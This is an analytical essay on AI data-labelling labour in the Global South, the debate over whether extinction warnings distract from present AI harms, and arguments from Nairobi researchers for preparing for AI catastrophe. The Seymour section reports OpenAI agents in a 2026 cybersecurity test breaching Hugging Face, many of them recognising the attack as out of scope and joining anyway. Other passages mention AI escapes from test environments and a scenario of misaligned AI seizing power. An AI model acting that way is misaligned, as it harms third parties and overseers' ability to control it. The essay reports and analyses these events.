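Workers have also organised outside the courts. Former Sama moderators helped form the African Content Moderators Union. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how former moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT made shared demands. In 2025, Kenyan annotators founded the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, written contracts and mental health care. It also represents people who find work through online platforms.

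*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

Some workers have become researchers. Mophat Okinyi, who has spoken publicly about labelling text for OpenAI at Sama, now works for Techworker Community Africa, a workers' group in Nairobi. He co-wrote a survey of 134 Kenyan data workers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey to describe how producing AI training data harms workers. Respondents reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material, which would make their terms on exposure worse than those at Sama, which offered a $70 bonus. Some worked directly for large technology companies,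 so outsourcing doesn't fully explain these conditions.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 81 data workers, 67 of whom were out of work at the time. Eleven people at Sama said they worked more than eight hours a day, though their contracts were for six to eight. At Majorel Kenya, most kept to their contracted hours. People who have lost a job may be more willing to talk and may remember it more bitterly, so the survey is better evidence of what happens than of how often it happens.

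Workers also have trouble getting their own records. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes requests that workers made under European data protection law. It reports that Sama gave two of them only some of their payslips. One of the two also received a birth certificate and a security bond that were missing from the other's file.

### Pay and conditions outside Kenya

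Some of the best recent data on pay comes from Egypt. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred people who find small tasks on platforms such as Microsoft's UHRS. They earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but only about $59 a month from the platforms, compared with a monthly minimum wage of about $147.

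The monthly figure is low mainly because respondents worked about 12 hours a week. Someone who earned $1.22 an hour for 40 hours a week would make about $211 a month, well above the minimum wage. Many would probably like to work those hours, since three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills, but the work is irregular. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Some waited more than a month for their money, and 120 used unofficial go-betweens in the United Arab Emirates to get it into Egypt. One respondent said a group who complained together about a pay cut was banned.

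Some of the tasks are not AI training, such as watching videos and subscribing to channels to make them look popular. The workers were well educated, though, and 60 percent had a science or technical degree. One asked whether to leave an engineering degree off their profile to get more work.

In the Philippines, the main complaint was about pay. In 2023, the Washington Post interviewed 36 freelancers who had worked through Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Of the 36, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had finished. Wilson and colleagues also cite interviews in India and Madagascar in which annotators described pervasive surveillance and rising productivity demands. The problem therefore extends beyond one firm in Nairobi, though it takes different forms. Sama's staff had a steady salary but worked with disturbing material,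 while most of the Egyptian workers had no salary and too little work.

### Experts and machine-made labels

Companies now give some annotation work to experts, because models answer ordinary questions well enough that finding their mistakes can take a lawyer or a mathematician. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would hire many more specialists. Mercor, an American firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and bankers to train models, said that year that it paid them an average of $85 an hour. That is more than 40 times the highest hourly take-home pay Perrigo found on the OpenAI project.

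Models also do some of the work. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model, instead of a person, judges which of two answers is less harmful, using a list of written principles. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Models write training text too, and Wilson and colleagues note that about 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 came from other models.

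None of this has ended low-paid annotation. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta years earlier but still labelled data for its AI. Some Kenyan annotators had been labelling video from Meta's smart glasses, and one said they saw everything, "from living rooms to naked bodies" (PressAfrik, *IA au Kenya*, in French).

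Muldoon and Wu cite the argument that demand for human labelling should continue because, as systems improve, customers ask for harder things, such as driving or reading medical scans, and each requires new examples. That argument dates from before models could produce good labels on their own, so it may not hold for much longer. AI companies rarely publish how many hours of human labelling they buy, or where, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the old work has disappeared. If machines take over the labelling, workers will avoid the trauma of the work but lose their wages.

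### Better than the alternatives

Outsourcing firms reply that they pay well by local standards. Sama has said that it offered four times the local minimum wage. Kenya had no single minimum wage when the OpenAI labellers worked there, so the claim depends on which rate Sama used. The minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Four times that is about $6, much more than the $3.74 Sama gave as the top of its range for the OpenAI project. The junior labellers Perrigo reported on took home slightly less than the receptionist's minimum, though their figure is after tax and the legal minimum is presumably before tax.

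Still, people took these jobs and were upset to lose them, so they probably had no better offer. An Egyptian who can earn $1.22 an hour at home may reasonably prefer that to the average job. Comparing these wages only with Californian ones leaves this out.

A job can be better than the alternatives and still be exploitative. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can benefit both sides. If a boatman demands a drowning man's house in return for rescuing him, both gain from the deal, but the boatman has still taken unfair advantage. Whether a deal is exploitative depends on whether the stronger side uses the other's lack of choices to impose terms that it could easily improve.

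By that standard, the OpenAI contract was exploitative. Junior labellers earned about as much as a receptionist for work that all four people Perrigo interviewed said had scarred them mentally. They also said counselling was rare and unhelpful. OpenAI could have doubled everyone's pay for about the price of one or two cars. It may not have known about the conditions, but it could have found out. The evidence is weaker for the Facebook moderators, whose claims no court has yet decided. It is mixed for Egypt, where the hourly rate looks ordinary and the complaints about delays, fees and bans are more serious.

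### When the contract leaves

Better terms might also lead to job losses. Sama's workers raised this concern in 2022, when managers told them that the OpenAI project was ending for their protection. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one said. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. About 200 more people lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating Facebook content. PressAfrik reported that after the 2026 layoffs, some staff blamed colleagues who had talked to journalists about the smart glasses, though nobody has shown that this was why Meta left.

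The Kenyan government has its own reasons to keep such contracts. Writing about a different lawsuit against Meta in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has effectively taken the company's side. A minister, an unemployed graduate and a traumatised moderator could disagree about what to do, and each could fairly claim to speak for Kenyans.

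The danger of losing contracts is real, but it is a weak argument against better pay. On Perrigo's figures, take-home wages were between a tenth and a sixth of OpenAI's price, so even a large rise would have added little to the bill. The danger is a stronger argument against campaigns that shame a single supplier, because the buyer can respond by leaving. Campaigners would do better to make buyers meet the same standards wherever they hire, so that they would save nothing by moving from Nairobi to Manila. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru similarly recommend that annotators in different countries organise together, with support from highly paid engineers, whom companies are more reluctant to lose.

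### Whether talk of extinction hides the work

Williams and colleagues also make the best-known argument connecting annotation work to fears about AI. They published their essay in October 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement of 2023, so their targets were films such as *The Terminator* and news stories about a Google engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient. They argue that such stories teach people to see AI as an independent being, when it depends on an "army" of badly paid people. Someone who thinks a machine acts on its own is less likely to ask who labelled its data. In their view, this suits companies, because workers with more power would slow the companies down.

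People who imagine AI as a mind may plausibly forget that other people trained it, but the essay's only evidence about attention is how widely the media covered the Google engineer. Williams and colleagues don't count stories about annotators or show that there would have been more without the stories about sentience. They also treat how a system was made as if it settled what the system can do, though an airliner built by thousands of workers can still crash. Their statement that machines with their own decision-making power are "far from reality" was easier to defend in 2022 than after the escapes from test environments in 2026.

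The evidence that other practices hid the work is much more direct. OpenAI did not disclose which outsourcing firms it used. Muldoon and Wu describe research on task platforms that keep workers anonymous and give them few ways to contact clients. Annotators who talked about Meta's glasses broke confidentiality clauses. After TIME's first story about Sama, a Lufthansa subsidiary had the firm remove evidence of their business relationship from Sama's website. Companies could have done all of this even if nobody had ever worried about extinction, and OpenAI's contracts with Sama predate the extinction statement by more than a year.

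Reporters could cover both annotation work and existential risk. TIME published Perrigo's investigation in January 2023, and in March it published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known doomers, calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Both got a great deal of attention. They may still have competed to some extent, since readers and lawmakers have limited time, but the conditions in Nairobi can't show whether anyone would have done more for Sama's workers if Yudkowsky's essay had never appeared.

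## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

The claim that attention to AI extinction reduces attention to present harms is harder to test than it looks, because it compares the actual world with one in which nobody issued the warnings. It also has four versions, since the public might worry less about present harms, journalists might cover them less, funders might spend less on them, or lawmakers might do less about them. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, voters could care a great deal about biased hiring software while their parliament debated only runaway AI.

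### The reply to the pause letter

The best-known statement of the claim was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Three days later, Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper at the centre of her dispute with Google, responded through her research institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In their view, the letter addressed none of three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people.

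They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, including workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering model outputs. Part of their objection was that people who think of a chatbot as a mind will blame the machine for what its builders did.

The reply overstates how far apart the two sides were. It acknowledges that the letter recommended watermarks to help people distinguish real from synthetic media, and it lists synthetic media among the neglected harms. Disclosure of training data and model designs would also help someone who feared dangerous capabilities. The two groups wanted some of the same rules, and much of their quarrel was about who should set priorities. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to the letter's priorities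 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

After the extinction statement that May, a writer in The Nation argued that the warnings were drowning out press coverage of stolen art, surveillance and underpaid workers in the Global South. The writer thought this was a deliberate marketing strategy that also let companies dictate the terms of regulation.

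El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the existential risk framing has three consequences. It directs funding and policy attention to problems nobody can yet work on. It lets dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. It also leads the public to accept present harm as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. El Louadi calls these consequences "observable" but asserts them without measuring any of them.

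### Seymour and "criti-hype"

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, the website Africa Is a Country published *The extinction pitch* by the Northern Irish writer Richard Seymour. Seymour (2026) uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". An employee who says that his company's product could end humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Seymour thinks that people like Coxon believe what they say, but he objects to how the belief serves the industry. He writes that "the risk is the justification", because a careful company has a reason to hurry if careless rivals might build the dangerous machine first.

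Seymour also rejects the theory behind the warnings, saying that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to speak of a model's "goals" when predicting its behaviour, but he thinks people who issue the warnings mistake this shorthand for a real cause inside the machine. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises the rest of the essay as arguing that unfounded threats divert opposition and regulation from companies that use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, from data centres that consume water and energy, and from poorly protected systems that criminals can exploit.

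His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had loosened the models' restrictions for the test and given them hacking tools, so Seymour concludes that they did as instructed and that "Nothing went rogue". However, Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* (in Greek) reports that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents recognised the attack as outside the scope of their test and took part anyway. OpenAI also described the agents as acting "without authorization".

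Seymour could still be right that the models have no inner life, but a system without one can still do harm, as an autopilot does if it flies a plane into a mountain. His criticism of OpenAI for sloppiness is stronger, and he could have supported it with another detail. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry to one week of a two-month episode. People who fear extinction and people who fear corporate power have equal reason to object to that restriction.

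Whether extinction talk sells AI is less clear than Seymour suggests. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that companies issue these warnings while raising historic amounts of capital, and Seymour notes that the warnings haven't hurt Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. But investors might have valued Anthropic as highly, or more highly, if it had offered the same products without the warnings. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the companies to a salesman whose microwave oven might destroy the human race. Seymour and Smith could both be partly right, since the warnings might impress investors but repel customers.

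Some critics on the left also dislike the argument that extinction warnings are hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, consider it "dangerously inadequate" for critics to spend their time exposing hype and calling doom talk advertising when people are already losing jobs and visas because of AI.

### Four ways warnings might distract

The most careful examination of the argument comes from philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

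- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

A second premise holds that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. A company that frightened the public to avoid regulation would be taking an odd risk, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

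They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but allow that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, cleaning a dataset of bias might do nothing to prevent loss of control, so a company with only one available team would have to choose between the two.

Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check the argument without trusting him, and most of it is a sound reply to people who treat distraction as proven, though it is a weaker case that distraction doesn't happen. Swoboda and colleagues say that fear of extinction may also draw attention to other risks, but they rely mostly on one 2023 article by Grunewald and describe its evidence as only "suggestive".

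They also seem not to notice how much they concede about international meetings. They accept that the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 emphasised existential risk, and consider this natural because climate summits likewise put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. But a summit can cover only a few topics, and a small country with no AI company to regulate may have few other places to raise its complaints, whereas California can pass its own law on deepfakes whatever diplomats discuss.

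### Public concern

Of the claims in this section, only the one about public concern has been tested directly in experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States; the second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain; and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

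Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with short introductions. One group read only about existential risk, one only about immediate harm and one only about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they occurred.

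The table gives the effects of the existential risk headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could have produced a result, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
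| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or didn't clearly change, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had also distracted people. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

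One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce the drop. A range calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 shows that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small drop is therefore still possible, but one as large as 0.42 would be surprising, at least among Americans.

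These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show much more. Participants read only five headlines, so the results may not hold for a year of coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a health minister with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi recruited no one in the Global South, and someone in Nairobi who knows a data annotator might react differently from someone in Ohio who has never heard of the job.

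A 2026 survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also found no sign that one fear had crowded out the rest. Researchers asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have had 12.5 percent, so the top risk had only about twice an even share. However, the five-year limit probably steered some experts away from more distant dangers.

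### Press coverage

Distraction looks most plausible in the press, at least for a week or two. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X in about 36 hours. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, quotes a New York Times headline from that month: "AI could possibly end humanity. How are humans supposed to process that?" Editors who put this on the front page had to leave another story off it, though not necessarily one about AI.

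Critics also say that reporters didn't question the warnings enough. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender, another author of "Stochastic Parrots", objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect adds that journalists treat people from the industry credulously, and ignore critics or label them "sceptics". Its example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god."

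Over longer periods the claim is harder to assess, partly because people mean different things by "less coverage". Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI in a month, six of them about present harm. A year later it runs forty in a month, twelve of them about present harm. The share has halved, from 60 to 30 percent, but the number of stories about present harm has doubled. A critic could call this distraction and a defender of the warnings could call it growth, and both would be using accurate numbers. Swoboda and colleagues make the defender's argument, citing Google searches that showed interest in AI ethics growing or holding steady as fear of extinction spread.

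The warnings can also give critics an audience. Seymour wrote his essay, which discusses wages and data centres, because of the resignation of Coxon, a researcher in California who had talked about extinction. Africa Is a Country and Jacobin, an American left-wing magazine, both published it, and Internazionale then summarised it in Italian.

To settle whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, a researcher would have to count stories about each kind of harm in the same outlets before and after a wave of warnings. The material for such a study exists. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses which harms the news media emphasise in 27 countries, including some in Africa and Asia. Comparing countries shows what editors care about in each place, but a researcher would also need to compare coverage from month to month to see whether stories about one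 kind of harm displace stories about another.

### Research money

Existential and near-term risks are more likely to compete for money than for people's concern, because a funder can't spend the same dollar twice. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, the security analyst Heather Ashby argues that governments should deal with both instead of treating limited resources as a reason to choose. This is fair advice for a government, but a foundation with one grant left to award has to choose.

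Gebru says that donors from effective altruism became major funders of her field and that their money changed who had influence. Her account doesn't show that research on present harms lost funding. Swoboda and colleagues say that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, but those organisations may still have received less than they otherwise would have.

Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers is indirect evidence on whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. They found about 150 papers on ethics for every one that dealt mainly with the subjects closest to those warnings, such as loss of control or dangerous capabilities, so those subjects can't have taken up much of the programme. However, fear of extinction may have attracted some of the people who now study the inner workings of models, and the count doesn't measure funding.

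The effect also depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Ashby names Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among the well-funded groups that lead on existential risk, but it has also given large sums to global health. If its donors moved a million dollars into AI safety, they might be taking it from malaria prevention rather than from a study of annotation work. People in poorer countries would then be worse off because of the extinction warnings, though not in the way critics of AI usually have in mind.

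### Law and political lock-in

Bareis and colleagues make the strongest claim about law, writing that the catastrophe narrative is already producing political lock-in, in which early decisions commit governments to a course that is hard to change. They give several examples. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. They also cite Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump, and the ties of Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance.

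These examples come from the introduction to a literature review, which doesn't test them. They show that people who fear extinction gained access to power, a change from ten years earlier, but not that this access led governments to neglect present harm. After von der Leyen's speech, the EU still adopted an AI Act with rules for hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. Bengio chaired one working group on the code, and another dealt with transparency and copyright.

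The American examples are weaker still. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, signed bills against deepfakes around the same time. In 2025 he signed one law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots, so action on one subject did not prevent action on the other. Andreessen and Vance seem unlikely to have moved fear of extinction to the centre of American policy. Andreessen has attacked the idea of existential risk in print, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

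Swoboda and colleagues cite Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 because he thought it held back American innovation. This removed protections against both present and future harms, and the motive was economic competition, not fear of extinction.

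There is more support for the narrower claim that warnings about losing control of AI lead lawmakers to propose ways to control it. After Coxon's warning, according to Axios, "countless members of Congress" called for new AI rules. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted companies to report containment failures and asked to co-sponsor a bill that would create a way to shut down dangerous models. These are sensible responses to an escaped model, but they would do little for a content moderator. They would be a distraction only if lawmakers would otherwise have used the time to protect workers, which seems doubtful in this Congress.

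Researchers now have better data to test this claim. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents, each scored from 1 to 3 for how fully it covers 24 types of risk. Such scores could show whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of dangerous capabilities rose. But the collection typically leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so it would miss the ordinary employment law that the workers who sued Meta in Kenya largely relied on.

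### Which present harms lose out

The argument usually treats extinction and present harm as the only two concerns, so that less talk of the first would mean more attention to the second. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and dystopia nor the usual focus on immediate harm adequately describes what AI could do to the Global South. The paper accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions whether it should be the top priority, and quotes an argument that wealthy parties end up "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

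Their British example shows how present harms can be overlooked even without a fixation on extinction. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The nearer dangers it wanted them to address were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. All are serious, and disinformation did great damage in Kenya before language models existed. But the list omits water use in Santiago and pay in Nairobi, and the committee did not mention workers in the chatbot supply chain.

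If people stopped discussing extinction, much of their attention might go to deepfakes in American elections rather than to harms in the Global South. Even El Louadi, writing from Tunis, lists observable harms that also concern critics in the United States, namely lost jobs, biased models and concentrated power. Silva and Oduro found that ethics researchers seldom name Black or African-diaspora communities.

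The evidence gives little reason to think that extinction warnings make people in the United States and Britain care less about present harms. Warnings can dominate the news for days and influence what legislators propose immediately afterwards, but the broader claims about budgets and law remain unproven. The evidence above doesn't settle any version of the claim that attention is diverted from harms in the Global South, including Singh and Vale's claim that researchers neglect these harms because superintelligence is more exciting to study.

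A modest study could start with Kenya, counting reports in Kenyan and foreign newspapers about the country's annotators and moderators in the weeks before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 and Coxon's resignation. It could compare these counts with coverage of another Kenyan labour dispute over the same periods. If reports about annotators fell after each warning and reports about the other dispute did not, the critics would have the kind of evidence they now lack.

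## Arguments from the Global South for preparing for AI catastrophe

Members of the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, want poorer countries to prepare for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. They accept that companies in rich countries are building most of the strongest models, but argue that the danger concerns the South as well, because a catastrophe would reach it too and some Southern governments could help to prevent one.

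Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the program, has made the case with two different groups of co-authors. He wrote with one group in 2023 on what Southern countries could do about the danger, and with the other in 2024 on how it could harm them.

### Data centres, labellers and copied models

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) point out that research on governing catastrophic AI risk concentrates on the United States, China and Europe, and they think it overlooks countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore. The system they worry about would outperform the best humans at advanced tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand its own strategic position. They cite others' arguments that such a system could cause a catastrophe instead of making their own, and ask the reader to treat the idea as plausible.

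Abungu and his co-authors start their case with computing power. Training a very capable model takes an enormous computer, a building to house it and electricity to run it. When they wrote, India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, one of them ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. AI companies had mostly trained their models close to home (GPT-4 in Iowa, for example). Abungu and his co-authors expect some training to move, because a company can train a model far from the people who will use it.

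A government with large data centres on its territory could make developers report big training runs, and pause them if a model was both very capable and misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. It could also carry out random inspections, fine companies that failed to report, and require the centres' owners to check who their customers are.

A company that disliked India's inspectors could train in Texas instead, so these rules would do little on their own. They would matter more if the United States had strict rules and companies wanted to escape them. Abungu and colleagues likewise expect American regulation to be the main restraint on American companies. They also assumed that a centre with ten megawatts of power could train the most capable models. Training now takes far more, so fewer countries could host it.

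They also want governments to raise the minimum wage for data labelling, require psychological support for workers and tax outsourcing firms more heavily. They note that these measures would help workers, but the main purpose is to make highly capable AI harder to build by making RLHF, the training method that relies on workers' rankings, more expensive.

The sums are probably too small to slow AI down, since OpenAI could have doubled its Kenyan labellers' pay at very little cost. Abungu and his co-authors concede that rich companies might simply pay. RLHF is also one of the ways developers make models behave, so if higher prices led a company to use less human feedback, or to replace it with feedback from another model, the resulting system could be less safe. Annotators have good reasons to demand better pay whether or not it slows AI down.

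The last technical lever is fine-tuning, which means further training a model that a company has published. The 2023 evidence on how much this could achieve was mixed. Researchers made a chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and when they used GPT-4 to grade its answers, it scored 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests showed that such copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style, not what it knew. A later model called Orca, trained on explanations as well as answers, did better.

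India has plenty of people who could do this work. One index credited Indian developers with 24.2 percent of the AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and American developers with 14 percent. Abungu and his co-authors propose requiring anyone who fine-tunes one of the most advanced models to assess the risks and report problems to a government agency. Developers would also need permission to release a fine-tuned model that rivalled the leading models and looked dangerous.

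This would catch careless developers but not malicious ones, who wouldn't ask for permission. It would also require a competent agency, which the paper admits most Southern countries lack. The paper treats India and Singapore as exceptions because they enforce their tax laws well. But Singapore is richer than most of Europe, and Abungu's next paper doesn't include it in the Global South.

### Precedents from medicine, climate and nuclear weapons

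Countries without frontier models could also influence the international rules. Abungu and colleagues support this with cases where poorer countries changed a treaty or how states applied it.

The clearest case is medicine. A 1994 trade agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, including those on drugs, for at least 20 years. Then HIV spread through South Africa, Brazil and many other countries that could not afford the patented treatments. Led by South Africa, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patents, and African governments asked for a special meeting on the subject. In November 2001, the organisation's members declared that governments could license local firms to make cheap copies. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import such copies.

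Climate talks followed a similar pattern. Before the 2015 Paris Agreement, India insisted that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should cut their emissions first. The agreement says that developed countries should take the lead with absolute cuts, and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

These cases show that poorer countries can win concessions, but the concessions were looser obligations for themselves. They might use the same skill to win exemptions from AI safety rules. Abungu and his co-authors warn that if Southern governments come to believe that highly capable AI is the key to development, they may support weak international rules and relax their privacy and labour laws to attract AI companies. The paper therefore recommends including these governments in negotiations from the start, since people who have to fight to be included tend to distrust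 the proposals they are then shown. It also proposes conferences to train officials on the risks.

Nuclear weapons offer a closer parallel, because the countries without them wanted stricter limits on the countries that had them. South Africa dismantled its own bombs and then became an influential voice for disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of Southern states, pressed the nuclear powers at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences. Abungu and his co-authors say this made the treaty considerably more democratic. But all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises still have their weapons. A coalition of states without frontier models might likewise improve the rules but find it much harder to make anyone give up a model.

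### Six reasons to care

The second paper came out through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, set a lower bar for "highly capable". They mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They give six reasons for concern, in this order:

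1. A harsher economy. Many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI can do office work, and later control factory robots, foreign companies may take the work home, while most of the gains go to the countries that build AI.
2. More damaging wars. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Autonomous weapons let attackers risk fewer of their own soldiers, and foreign governments could supply them to armed groups, as several have reportedly done with drones in Sudan. AI could also help people design biological weapons.
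3. Lasting dictatorship. Software can watch and threaten dissidents around the clock. Unlike soldiers, it is unlikely to refuse an order out of conscience or overthrow the dictator. In many Southern countries, courts and civil society are too weak to stop this.
4. Manipulation. Surveys find that people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do. Literacy is also lower in some regions, at 66 percent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020 against 89 percent worldwide.
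5. Cultural subordination. Models learn mainly from Western text, and human feedback can add more Western values. One study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to RLHF.
6. Mass death. Developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want, and human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake. A system with the wrong goals might then take power from people, in the worst case killing everyone.

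Only the last of these requires AI to escape human control, so a reader who thinks machine takeover is a fantasy could still accept most of the paper. The fifth could have come from Png or any other decolonial critic, and the first resembles Singh and Vale's worry about call centres.

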